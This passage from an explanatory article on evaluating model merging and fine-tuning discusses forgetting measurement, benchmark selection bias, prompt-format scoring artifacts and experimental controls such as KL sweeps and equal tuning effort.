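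However, the worst score is noisier than the average, and picking it after seeing the results biases it downward, whereas picking the best ratio biases the result upward. On one chart-reading test the original model scored 28.0 with a standard error of 2.8, so an unchanged model could easily seem to lose 10%. CountBenchQA was the worst benchmark for both CFA and the α = 0.6 blend, but their scores of 79.6 and 74.1 differed by only about 1.3 standard errors. The worst-k curve is most useful for finding a possible loss, which the developer can then check with more questions.

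Benchmarks can't detect losses in skills they don't test. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) combine 28 benchmarks to measure what a model can do with ideal prompting, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows formats and other instructions. After they trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on legal data, its scores rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. A developer who tested only those two popular benchmarks would have missed the decline.

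Thede and colleagues then used TIES to merge fine-tuned legal models with the assistants they came from. Giving the fine-tuned model a larger share increased both legal skill and forgetting, and they conclude that merging can't separate the two. Merging can still be useful, because merged models can trade one capability for another at every ratio and still score well above the chord baseline. Some of the changes they count as forgetting, such as shorter replies, may also be harmless or even welcome.

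### Prompt format and the aligned model's score

The prompt format can make an aligned model score below its actual ability, so that a blend looks like an improvement. Base models usually do well when a prompt lists a few solved questions and stops where the next answer should begin. An aligned model has been trained to respond to prompts with chat markers and to reply in sentences, perhaps after some reasoning. A test that compares only the probabilities of the option letters leaves no room for that reasoning, and a program that extracts the answer from a written reply may miss a correct answer in an unexpected place.

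Suppose an assistant answers 50 of 100 questions correctly but gives eight of those answers in a format the scoring program can't read. It scores 42%. A blend that answers 48 correctly, all in the right format, scores 48%, an apparent gain of six points even though it gives fewer correct answers. A better prompt or a more tolerant scoring program would recover more than the blend did.

Reporting how many replies the program could read would expose this. Thede and colleagues measure it separately, with versions of MMLU-Pro and GSM8K that require answers in a fixed structure. Legal fine-tuning lowered the Llama models' score on these by 9.2%. Each model should also be tested both in the format that suits it best and in a format that stays the same for every ratio. A gain in both is much better evidence of recovered skill than a gain only in a base-model format.

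### Controls

A study that recommends averaging should rule out simpler explanations for its results:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Chord baseline | A random choice between the two models would do as well |
| Earlier checkpoints from the same run | Shorter training would do as well |
| Several KL penalties and learning rates | Gentler training would do as well |
| Equal tuning effort for every method | The winner had more tries |
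| Similar gains on the new task | A method forgot little because it learned little |
| Repeated training runs | One run was lucky |

A KL sweep is informative only if training works at each setting. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, PPO collapsed when the penalty was weak. Going back to three iterations before a collapse and resetting the network that estimates future reward led to a much higher reward, but training still tended to collapse 10 to 20 iterations later. A better PPO setup might therefore have made the KL penalty more competitive with averaging.

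Equal tuning effort matters for comparisons between merging methods too. Lin and colleagues tuned their layer-wise method by trying ten values of a setting that limits how much the ratio can vary between layers, then keeping the best model. Plain averaging has no such setting, so it produces only one model at each α. If they chose the best layer-wise model using the same benchmarks they plotted, some of that method's advantage is selection bias.

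Kumar and colleagues check that methods learned a similar amount before comparing what they forgot. They include a baseline in the main comparison only if its gain on the new task is at least 80% of the median gain from the reinforcement-learning baselines. On visual puzzles, this rule excluded the method CPO, which forgot almost nothing but gained only 39 points, compared with a median of 62. Averaged models need the same check, because a blend with α near zero will always appear to forget very little.
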